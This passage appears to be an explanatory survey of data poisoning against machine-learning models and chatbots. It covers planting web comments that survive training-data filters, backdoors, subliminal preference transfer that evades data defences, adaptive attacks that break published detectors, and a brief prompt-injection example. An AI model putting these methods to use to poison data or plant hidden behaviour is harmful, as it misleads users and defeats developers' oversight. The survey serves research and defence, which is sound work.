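# Data poisoning: how attackers and defenders adapt, and why the number of attacks is hard to measure

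## What data poisoning is and what a count of it would count

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so a person who controls some of the examples can control some of the behaviour without changing the model directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Much of the research since then has concerned image classifiers, but interest has widened now that companies train chatbots on text from the open web, where almost anyone can write. Researchers have demonstrated many attacks in the laboratory, but it is much harder to say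 how often people poison real systems, partly because the question has several meanings.

### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

A model consists of numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the error would be smaller next time. For an image classifier, the desired output is a label that somebody attached to the picture. A language model trains on plain text and has to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The program compares the prediction only with the text, so a false sentence changes the parameters in the same way as a true one.

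A comment under a recipe on a cooking site might ask which water filter is best and answer with the name of one brand. Before the comment can influence a chatbot, a crawler, which is a program that downloads pages in bulk, has to fetch the page. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public web archive that stores each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. That raw page usually includes comments but not most advertisements, because scripts load those afterwards. Next, an extraction program removes menus and other surrounding material and keeps the main text. Filtering rules then discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, one classifier discards pages in the wrong language, and another scores the remaining pages for quality.

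Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through all this. They posted nothing on live sites. They scanned 181,857 archived pages, found comment sections on 3.4% of them, put planted text in place of real comments, and ran the pages through the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still held them passed the filters. Multiplying the three shares gives the inclusion probability, the chance that content planted on the web ends up in a finished training set:

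0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

That chance is per crawled page, including the great majority of pages that have nowhere to comment. For a comment already on a crawled page, the same figures imply a chance of about 4%. Other developers filter differently, so neither number applies directly to a commercial model.

If the comment gets in, the model trains on it during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text across all the data. A pretrained model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. The developer then shapes its behaviour in shorter stages called fine-tuning, training it on good answers that people have written and then often on people's judgements of which answer is better. Poison can enter here too, since developers may collect this material from large numbers of contributors.

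Fine-tuning can also weaken the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Graf and colleagues pretrained small language models on data with planted preferences between rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. They then checked which of two statements, identical except for the brand, each model rated as more likely. Without poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the target brand in 52.5% of pairs, close to chance. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the share rose to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a fine-tuned model without the poison.

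In the last step, a user asks about water filters and the model generates a reply from its parameters. Many chatbots also search the web at that point and add the results to the text the model works from, so the comment can also reach the answer without going through training.

### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Retrieval manipulation means planting content that a chatbot finds by search when it answers. It doesn't change the trained model, and its effect ends when the page disappears or drops out of the search results. Data poisoning changes the model's parameters, so its effect lasts until the developer retrains or otherwise corrects the model. The two can look identical to a person asking a chatbot about water filters.

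Prompt injection also works on a finished model, but the planted text is a command. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a line hidden in an email can make an assistant with access to the inbox forward messages to a stranger. Evasion means altering an input, rather than the training data, so that a finished model misjudges it. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

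People define "poisoning" differently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use the term only for tampering with data, while others include what the review calls model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished, compromised model. *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, extends the term further to the information a model uses in operation, and its examples include prompt injections against ChatGPT and Gemini. Counting the same attacks under that definition would give a larger total than counting only those on training data.

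### Aims and attackers

Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system, from "black-box" attackers, who work from partial knowledge, a substitute model or the system's replies to queries. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but it shows how bad an attack could be. Graf and colleagues study a far weaker attacker, an ordinary web user who can post text and run publicly available filters but has no access to the developer's data, code or model.

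The literature describes three usual aims for attackers. General damage makes the model worse overall. For example, spammers pad junk mail with ordinary words until the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that people stop using it. A targeted error affects only chosen inputs, as when a malware scanner misses one family of ransomware but works properly on everything else. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor might misread stop signs only when they have a small sticker on them.

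Victims are much more likely to notice some of these than others. General damage usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. A targeted error or a backdoor can leave those figures almost unchanged. A chatbot poisoned to prefer one brand of water filter doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because researchers designed the scheme for classifiers, which have right and wrong labels. The preference needs no trigger, and a chatbot that recommends the filter has not made an obvious mistake.

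Possible poisoners have different motives. Spammers want their messages delivered, and around 2016 some of them sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Commercial promoters want recommendations. States want their version of events repeated, and ExecutiveGov describes a study of a pro-Russian network of websites that apparently tried to get its material into the output of AI models. Insiders, a danger that ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* mentions, might act out of a grievance or for money. An employee with write access to a dataset can bypass the crawler and most of the filters, so the 0.13% above does not apply to that case.

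Artists and protesters mostly object to companies taking work from the web without consent. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn wrong associations. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. Protesters have Poison Fountain, a web service that produces text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers. Public evidence overrepresents these two groups because they advertise what they do, while the other groups have good reason to keep quiet.

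Even public activity is hard to classify. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 anti-AI actions. They classified only 151 of these (4.6%) as data poisoning, but they put most posts about Nightshade, which is mentioned 465 times, under "image cloaking". Many of the "actions" are also people discussing a tool, with no sign that they used it.

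### Attempts, training sets and models

"How common is poisoning?" can mean how many attempts people make, how many training sets contain poison, or how many deployed models behave differently because of it. These numbers can differ widely, as a hypothetical campaign shows.

The water filter's maker hires a marketing firm, whose software tries to leave the comment on 200,000 web pages. If Graf and colleagues' rates apply here, about 6,800 of those pages have a comment section, and about 270 of the planted comments remain after extraction and filtering. Five companies assemble training sets that year. Three start from the same crawl and filter it in much the same way, so each ends up with roughly 270 copies of the comment. The fourth strips out comment sections, and the fifth licenses its text from publishers.

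All five companies release a chatbot. At two of the three with poisoned data, the comments have no effect. This is to be expected, because 270 short comments total about 10,000 words, while the smallest dose in Graf and colleagues' brand tests was 0.001% of the training tokens, or ten million tokens in a trillion-token dataset. A backdoor may need much less; 250 documents were enough in one set of experiments. The third company also copies questions and answers from its crawl into its fine-tuning data. That dataset is far smaller, so the same comments make up a much larger share of it, and the company's chatbot starts to favour the filter.

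The count could therefore be one campaign, 6,800 posted comments or 200,000 attempts, depending on the unit. Three in five training sets contain poison, but one in five chatbots behaves differently, so a report could accurately state either that most training sets are poisoned or that most chatbots are unaffected.

The numbers can also grow from one stage to the next. Common Crawl feeds many datasets, so a single planted page can appear in several of them. If the affected company let others download its model and forty firms built products on it, the count of affected models could reach forty-one without anyone posting another comment.

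Zhang and colleagues report a real case in which different ways of counting give different totals. They looked for the output of anti-AI tools at eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of those addresses. They also scanned part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset drawn from earlier crawls, to see whether such pages get into a finished dataset, and found one page among more than 443 million documents. They did not train a model on the material, so the number of models it changed is unknown.

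The study's total would change a good deal under different counting rules. Only 14 of the 564 documents came from Poison Fountain. The rest, like the page in FineWeb, came from "tarpits", mazes of machine-made pages meant mainly to waste a crawler's time. Most of the 564 arguably would not count under a definition that requires an intention to change a model. Common Crawl also held 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another tarpit. Zhang and colleagues left these out of the main count because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites, although the documents made up 88.5% of all the tool output they found in the archive.

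Outsiders can check Common Crawl because it publishes an index and the stored pages. Commercial crawlers, as Zhang and colleagues note, publish neither what they fetch nor what they keep, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, few developers of large models release key details of their data sources. An attack on a commercial model can therefore go unpublished because the attacker hid it so well that nobody else knows, or because the victim found it, removed it and said nothing. In the second case, the company has a record of the attack that no search of public data will find. In the invented campaign, the company that stripped out comment sections might have done so because an engineer spotted the water-filter comments, and its customers would be unable to tell.

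## Mathematical models of the contest between poisoner and defender

Attackers and victims both have reasons to keep quiet, so researchers have also studied poisoning without relying on records of real attacks, by calculating the most harm an attack could do against a given defence. The results depend heavily on what each side knows and who acts first.

### Two-level optimisation

A poisoner chooses data, and the developer's training program then turns that data into parameters. Cinà and colleagues describe poisoning with a general formula in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

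max over P of L(V, θ*)

where θ* = arg min over θ of ℓ(D ∪ P, θ)

In the lower line, the developer trains the model on D ∪ P, the clean data D combined with the poison P. θ are the model's parameters, and ℓ is the training loss, the error that training reduces. "Arg min" means the value of θ that makes this loss smallest, so θ* are the trained model's parameters. In the upper line, the attacker looks for the P that makes L as large as possible, knowing that the developer will train on it. L is the trained model's loss on V, a set of clean examples the attacker uses to measure the damage. A limit on P, such as a maximum number of examples, represents the attacker's resources.

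The upper line changes with the attacker's aim, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for each of the three usual aims. For general damage, the attacker maximises the average loss. For a targeted error, the attacker maximises the share of chosen inputs on which the output falls outside a "safe set" of acceptable answers. The safe set can include some mistakes. For example, a self-driving car can safely mistake a lane marking for a person, but not the reverse. For a backdoor, the attacker maximises the share of inputs for which some permitted trigger can move the output outside the safe set.

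Nobody can solve the formula exactly for a large model, because each candidate P needs its own training run to find θ*. Two-level problems are hard even in their simplest form, where every expression is linear. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, note that this form is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. Researchers who build attacks therefore rely on approximations. An attack may do little damage in an experiment because the defence is strong or because the search for P was poor.

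### Why the order of moves matters

An early model of the contest, in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), deals with spam and gives both sides costs and rewards. It models evasion rather than poisoning, because the spammer alters messages sent to a filter that has already been trained. The filter scores each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold, and each harmless word the spammer adds takes off 2 points but makes the advertisement less clear, which costs 1 cent in lost sales. Three words get the message through for 3 cents, so the spammer adds them only if delivery is worth more than that. The filter's owner can make the same calculation and retrain the filter to account for the altered messages.

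Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own, but there were too many possible strategies for this to be practical, so they had the players take turns. They also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter, which they admitted is unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it, and found efficient methods for filters that add up scores, as the one in Dalvi and colleagues' model does.

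Later work used Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the email provider leads by choosing the filter that will work best after spammers have adapted to it. The two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites, since a fraudster wants profit and gains nothing from the provider's other problems. A provider who prepares for the most harmful spam possible may therefore give up accuracy for no benefit.

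Poisoning reverses the roles because the poison has to be in place before training starts. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) models the attacker as the leader, who adds a small amount of poison to a clean dataset, and the developer as the follower, who trains on the result. This restates the two-level formula as a game.

A simple game shows how much the order of moves can matter. A poisoner can write poison of type A or type B, and a developer can use only one filter, which catches one type. If the developer sees the poison first, they pick the matching filter and always catch it. If the poisoner sees the filter first, they pick the other type and always get through. If neither sees the other's choice and both choose at random, the filter catches the poison half the time.

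In practice, the poisoner usually commits first. Someone who posts comments in March can't see the filter that a developer will run on them in October, which may use detectors that didn't exist in March, and can't remove the copies that an archive has already stored. But the developer may have to find a few hundred poisoned comments among trillions of words, so the usual situation is closer to the version of the game in which both sides guess.

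Publishing a filter changes this. The attacker that Graf and colleagues studied could run a draft comment through the public tools behind Dolma 3 and rewrite it until it passed. If the developer uses the same tools for its next dataset, the next poisoner has the last move. Keeping the filter secret helps the developer, because a poisoner then has to wait for the next model to come out, and even then may not know whether the filter removed the poison or the poison had no effect. A spammer, by contrast, can learn about a secret email filter within hours by sending test messages.

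### A filter with a fixed radius

One case is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the training data are points and the model has to learn only where their average lies. The clean points average to 0, which the developer knows from trusted data. A filter discards every point farther than R from that centre, and poison makes up a fraction e of the points that remain. The new average is then

(1 − e) × 0 + e × (average of the poison)

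All the surviving poison lies within R, so its average does too, and the poison can shift the result by at most e × R.

With e = 1% and R = 10, the largest possible shift is 0.1. In a dataset of 10,000 points, 9,900 are clean and the attacker places the other 100 at a distance of 10. If the attacker puts the 100 points at a distance of 50, the filter removes them all and the shift is zero. At a distance of 5, the filter keeps them, but they move the average by only 0.05. If half go to the left and half to the right, they cancel out. The attacker's best reply is to put every point just inside R, on the same side.

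The developer could then cut R to 5, which halves the possible damage but also discards every honest point between 5 and 10. In real data those might be rare dialects or unusual medical cases. The developer could instead keep R secret. Suppose the attacker thinks R is equally likely to be 6 or 10. Points just inside 10 survive only half the time, for an expected shift of 0.05, while points just inside 6 always survive and give a shift of 0.06. The attacker therefore does better by placing points just inside 6. If R is actually 10, keeping it secret has cut the damage from 0.1 to 0.06 without discarding any more honest data.

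The bound assumes that the filter's centre is reliable. If the developer centres the filter on the average of the poisoned data, the poison moves the centre too, although with 1% poison this only raises the maximum shift from 0.1 to about 0.101. A more serious limit is that the bound applies to an average. A backdoor hardly changes a model's typical behaviour, so this kind of filter protects much better against general damage than against backdoors.

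### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the result. The bound e × R is a very simple example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents one that works for neural networks, whatever the inserted data contains.

Their method divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice, and lets the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice using only that example's content, so adding poison can't move other examples between slices. One added example therefore enters one slice and can change at most one model's vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example lets the attacker dictate that model's vote.

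Suppose there are 1,000 slices and the models vote 620 to 380 that a picture shows a stop sign. Each vote that the attacker turns takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so 120 turned votes would close the 240-vote gap and produce a tie. Adding or removing an example affects only one slice, so the attacker cannot change the answer by adding or removing up to 119 examples, or 120 if the tie-breaking rule favours "stop sign". Altering an example counts as a removal and an addition, which can affect two slices, so the same vote protects against only about 60 alterations.

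The certificate applies to only one input, and a closer vote on another picture gives a weaker guarantee. It also guarantees only that the answer would stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger alone would not fool a clean model. A wide voting margin on a picture containing the trigger still shows that a small amount of poison did not decide the answer. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test such pictures in advance.

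More slices allow larger certificates, up to half the number of slices, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on two standard collections of images:

| Images | Slices | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated on the median image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
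| Small colour photographs (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small colour photographs (50,000) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small colour photographs (50,000) | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something from 20 examples. Photographs are harder. With 1,000 slices, each model trained on about 50 photographs and was right only 23% of the time by itself.

Large language models make the problem much worse. Sosnin and colleagues object that voting can mean training and storing thousands of models, running all of them for every answer, and collecting thousands of times more data than one model needs. Wang and Feizi show that this objection overstates the training burden, because each model is trained on less data and can be smaller. In their test on about 1.3 million images, 16 narrow models took a total of 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model.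 However, the 16 models took roughly six to eight times as long to classify new images.

A thousand slices of a trillion-token dataset would hold a billion tokens each, far too little to train a capable chatbot. Running a thousand full-sized models would also take about a thousand times as much computation for every reply, and smaller models would be even less capable. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate could never exceed 500 documents. In the invented water-filter campaign, 270 comments on different pages survived filtering, more than a 620 to 380 vote can cover. A cleverer scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, a 2022 paper, implies that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

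Written answers are also difficult to vote on, because a thousand chatbots might give a thousand differently worded replies. They can vote on one token at a time, but then every model has to wait for the result before continuing. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, made this work for fine-tuning on a narrow task, choosing which software tool an assistant should use. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples to change the output to a different valid tool call. The time per answer on a single graphics processor rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though enough processors working in parallel would bring it back down. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so the certificate doesn't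 cover poison from pretraining.

Certificates can also greatly understate how much poisoning a defense can withstand. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach small models which replies people prefer, far more than their certificates covered. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models and less than 6% against groups of 20 models that voted.

Sosnin and colleagues' method, which doesn't use voting, follows ordinary training and keeps a range for every parameter, wide enough to include every value that the permitted poison could produce. They then look for the worst behaviour within those ranges. In the simplest case this takes only about four times as much computation as normal training. If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, training has to cap how much any one example can change the parameters, much as R caps the distance of a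 point. But the ranges can become too wide to be useful, and voting has so far scaled to larger models.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a defender's inspection of a finished model can fail completely when the person who trained it is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the program approves the loan.

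One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest company alters the program so that it secretly checks the small details of each application for a valid signature. However many applications the bank submits, without the key it has no practical way to find even one on which the altered program behaves differently from the original. This backdoor works for any model, but only against a bank that can't look inside the program.

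Another version goes undetected even when someone inspects all the parameters and training data. The company follows the agreed training method and changes only its starting random numbers, choosing ones that look random to everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one that learns from randomly chosen features and one with a single hidden layer, but not for the much deeper networks behind chatbots.

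All these proofs assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. They also assume a malicious trainer who can edit the model or choose its random numbers, whereas someone who poisons data by posting comments on a recipe site can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, because existing statistical tests can pick up traces of them.

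Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit on poisoners. It applies when the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples, meaning the outputs that the attacker pairs with them. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise new triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

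Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one of the numbers, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacked models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

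The proof assumes that the defender already has a good supply of labelled triggers, but a real defender may have none. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers, after specifying which bad output to look for. This supplied enough examples when up to eight separate phrases had to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. A poisoner who can't rely on cryptography can still benefit when the defender doesn't know what to look for.

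### How far the models apply to real attackers

An upper bound on the damage from poisoning applies regardless of the attacker's skill. If the best possible poison can shift an average by 0.1, a website owner who serves random errors to a crawler can't shift it by more than that with the same share of the data.

Predictions about what attackers will do apply less easily to real attackers. The attacker who puts every point just inside R knows the radius and cares only about moving the average, while a protester may care more about making a public gesture. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders of email as a single player, but poisoners may work against each other. If two rival makers of water filters each control 1% of the points in the radius example and push in opposite directions, the average doesn't move, although 2% of the data is poison.

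The models also assume an amount of poison rather than predict it. A developer can calculate the effect of e = 1% even if the true share is zero, and a certificate for 120 examples holds whether or not anyone has attacked. The model by Dalvi and colleagues comes closest to predicting whether an attack will happen, since its spammer gives up when the cost exceeds the reward. Applying that model to poisoning would require estimates of what a campaign costs, how likely it is to work and what a changed answer is worth to the attacker.

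## Attacks and defences tested against each other

Whether a poisoning campaign is worthwhile depends partly on how well defences work, which researchers test by running attacks against them. These tests tend to follow a cycle in which one group publishes a defence, another breaks it with an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of that defence), and someone proposes a new defence.

### Filters for unusual examples

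A simple defence is to remove training examples that look unusual and train on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind. One discards examples too far from the average of their class, much like the filter with radius R. Another measures that distance only along the line between the averages of the two classes. The other three discard, respectively, examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly, and examples that don't share the data's main patterns of variation. These filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but nobody had designed those attacks to get past filters.

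Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that could get past the filters. They placed poisoned examples close together, because a filter that looks for isolated examples will keep one that has several near neighbours. They also added the filters to the two-level formula as limits on P, so that the search considered only poison likely to get through. In two of their three attacks, they saved time by first choosing parameters that would cause many mistakes on new examples, then looking for poison that would lead training towards those parameters. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to find poison that raised a spam filter's error to 17%, compared with 286 minutes for a more direct search.

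In the main tests, Koh and colleagues ran each data filter separately against the same poison, which amounted to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed the most unusual-looking 5% of each class. With the filter that worked best in each case, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for the spam detector and from 12% to 29% for a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the training method and the test examples. When the attacker did not know the test examples, the strongest attack raised the spam filter's error to 19% instead of 24%. When the developer's training method differed from the one the attacker expected, filtering out badly fitting examples prevented much of the damage. All the models were simple linear classifiers, and the attacks aimed at general damage, which usually requires controlling more data than causing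 a targeted error does.

Koh and colleagues expected better filters to stop their attacks, and new attacks to defeat those filters. Research on backdoors has followed this pattern. Several detectors examine the internal values that a trained model computes for each image, because the values for poisoned images often form a separate cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed this for a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed poisoned images whose internal values blended in with those of clean images, by weakening the link between the trigger and the false label and varying the trigger. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes how adaptive attacks weaken three other detectors, and proposes a new one intended to withstand them.

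### Phantom Transfer

Text gives an attacker more room to hide poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) instructed a language model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and to keep its answers short. They then had it answer a public set of 52,000 questions and requests. The researchers deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns referring to the target, or in which a second language model detected any favour towards it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary data for teaching a chatbot to be concise. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model had answered "A software intermediary."

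Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target. Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. Subliminal learning had largely failed between models from different families, but Phantom Transfer worked even when Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on them. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different developers learn similar associations between styles of wording and particular subjects, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

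They report that the poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, although one of these was a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. In one of the stronger defences, a language model was given the target and a description of how the attack worked, and removed any answer it classified as suspicious. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often two OpenAI models named the target when asked 50 differently worded questions about their favourite leader, country and so on. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

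| Model and target | Random tenth removed | Filtered by an informed model | All answers paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
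| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be chance. Paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan on the smaller model from 78% to 24%, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. In a further test on that model, they trained a classifier on samples of the actual poison, which a real defender wouldn't have. It stopped the attack completely for Stalin, but the figures for the other three targets stayed between 34% and 56%. The defences therefore had some effect, but none reliably stopped the attack. Informed models removed all the poison from several older kinds of attack, so the defences weren't simply bad filters.

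A bigger limitation is how much access the attacker needs. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. The effect also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. This suits a dishonest supplier of fine-tuning data much better than someone posting comments on websites. Draganov and colleagues also tested only short answers, and did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

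The researchers recommend that developers also check where data comes from and audit the finished model, including its internal workings. Their own audits, which relied on the models' replies, had mixed results. When they asked models directly about their preferences, a language model used as a judge flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. They then made a backdoored model that favoured Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning was much less effective on this model, and an automated auditing tool barely distinguished either poisoned model from a clean one.

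### Comparing data from separate sources

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that doesn't require recognising the poison. It considers a company that buys data for the same task from several suppliers. The useful skill should appear in most of the datasets, while one supplier's poison should appear only in that supplier's data.

The company fine-tunes a separate model on each dataset, and the models then generate new answers together, one token at a time. In the simplest version, each possible token gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and the results are scaled up to total 100%. If one model gives a brand name 60% and another gives it 2%, the brand gets 2% before scaling, whereas an average would give it 31%. The company then trains a fresh model on the new answers, so only that model has to run after training.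 The method resembles Levine and Feizi's voting, but it divides the data by supplier, so it can cope with a supplier who poisons every example.

In one test, two datasets both taught models to end their answers with a joke, and each also taught a hidden preference for a different animal. The final model ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's. In another test, three of four datasets contained bad medical advice, but at most 5% of the final model's medical answers were bad, because a change had to be supported by all four datasets, so the clean one could block it. When support from only three was required, 36 of 80 answers were bad.

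Requiring every supplier to agree can also remove a useful skill if one supplier leaves it out. The method fails if one attacker poses as several suppliers. Narang and colleagues have not tested it against suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it. Many earlier defences failed that kind of test.

### How defences get tested

The best-known recent example of such failures concerns prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to produce content its developer has forbidden), not poisoning. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Against adaptive attacks, the rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences, and for one it rose from 2% to 96%.

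The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose search programs run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose a method to suit each defence. Their programs proposed a prompt, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

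A poisoner can rarely work this way, because feedback on each attempt comes much more slowly. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often poisoning would succeed. The criticism of the original tests also applies to poisoning, and Nasr and colleagues cite poisoning and backdoor defences that failed in the same way. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of proposed defences. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Most defences were tested on just three datasets.

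### Attacks that fail under new conditions

Tests of attacks have similar weaknesses. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created the experiments behind four well-known attacks on image classifiers, then changed the conditions. Two of the attacks had succeeded 92% and 88% of the time. Their success rates fell to 51% and 19% when the victim used a common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped its training images, both standard practice. The first attack, feature collision, tries to make the model misread one particular photograph. It worked only 7% of the time when the researchers flipped that photograph left to right.

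They then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. The attacker could poison 1% of the images and alter each one only slightly. These are the success rates on small colour photographs:

| Attack | Re-created original test | Benchmark, attacker knows the model | Benchmark, attacker doesn't know the model | Benchmark, model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
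| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

In the two middle columns, the victim starts with a model trained on clean images and trains only its last layer on the poisoned set.

Poisoning image classifiers may be practical despite these results, because Schwarzschild and colleagues did not redesign the attacks for the new conditions, as a determined attacker would. A newer attack called Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time against models trained from scratch, and 32% of the time on a second set of images. However, the success rates reported for both attacks and defences can be too optimistic, because researchers have often tested their attacks on convenient victims and their defences against convenient attacks.

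### Poison that can't be updated

A poisoner also has to deal with defences that don't exist yet. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that slightly alter people's photographs before they post them online, to stop face-recognition systems trained on those photographs from recognising the same people elsewhere. The tools worked against an ordinary system, which had an error rate of 55% to 77% for people who used the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else.

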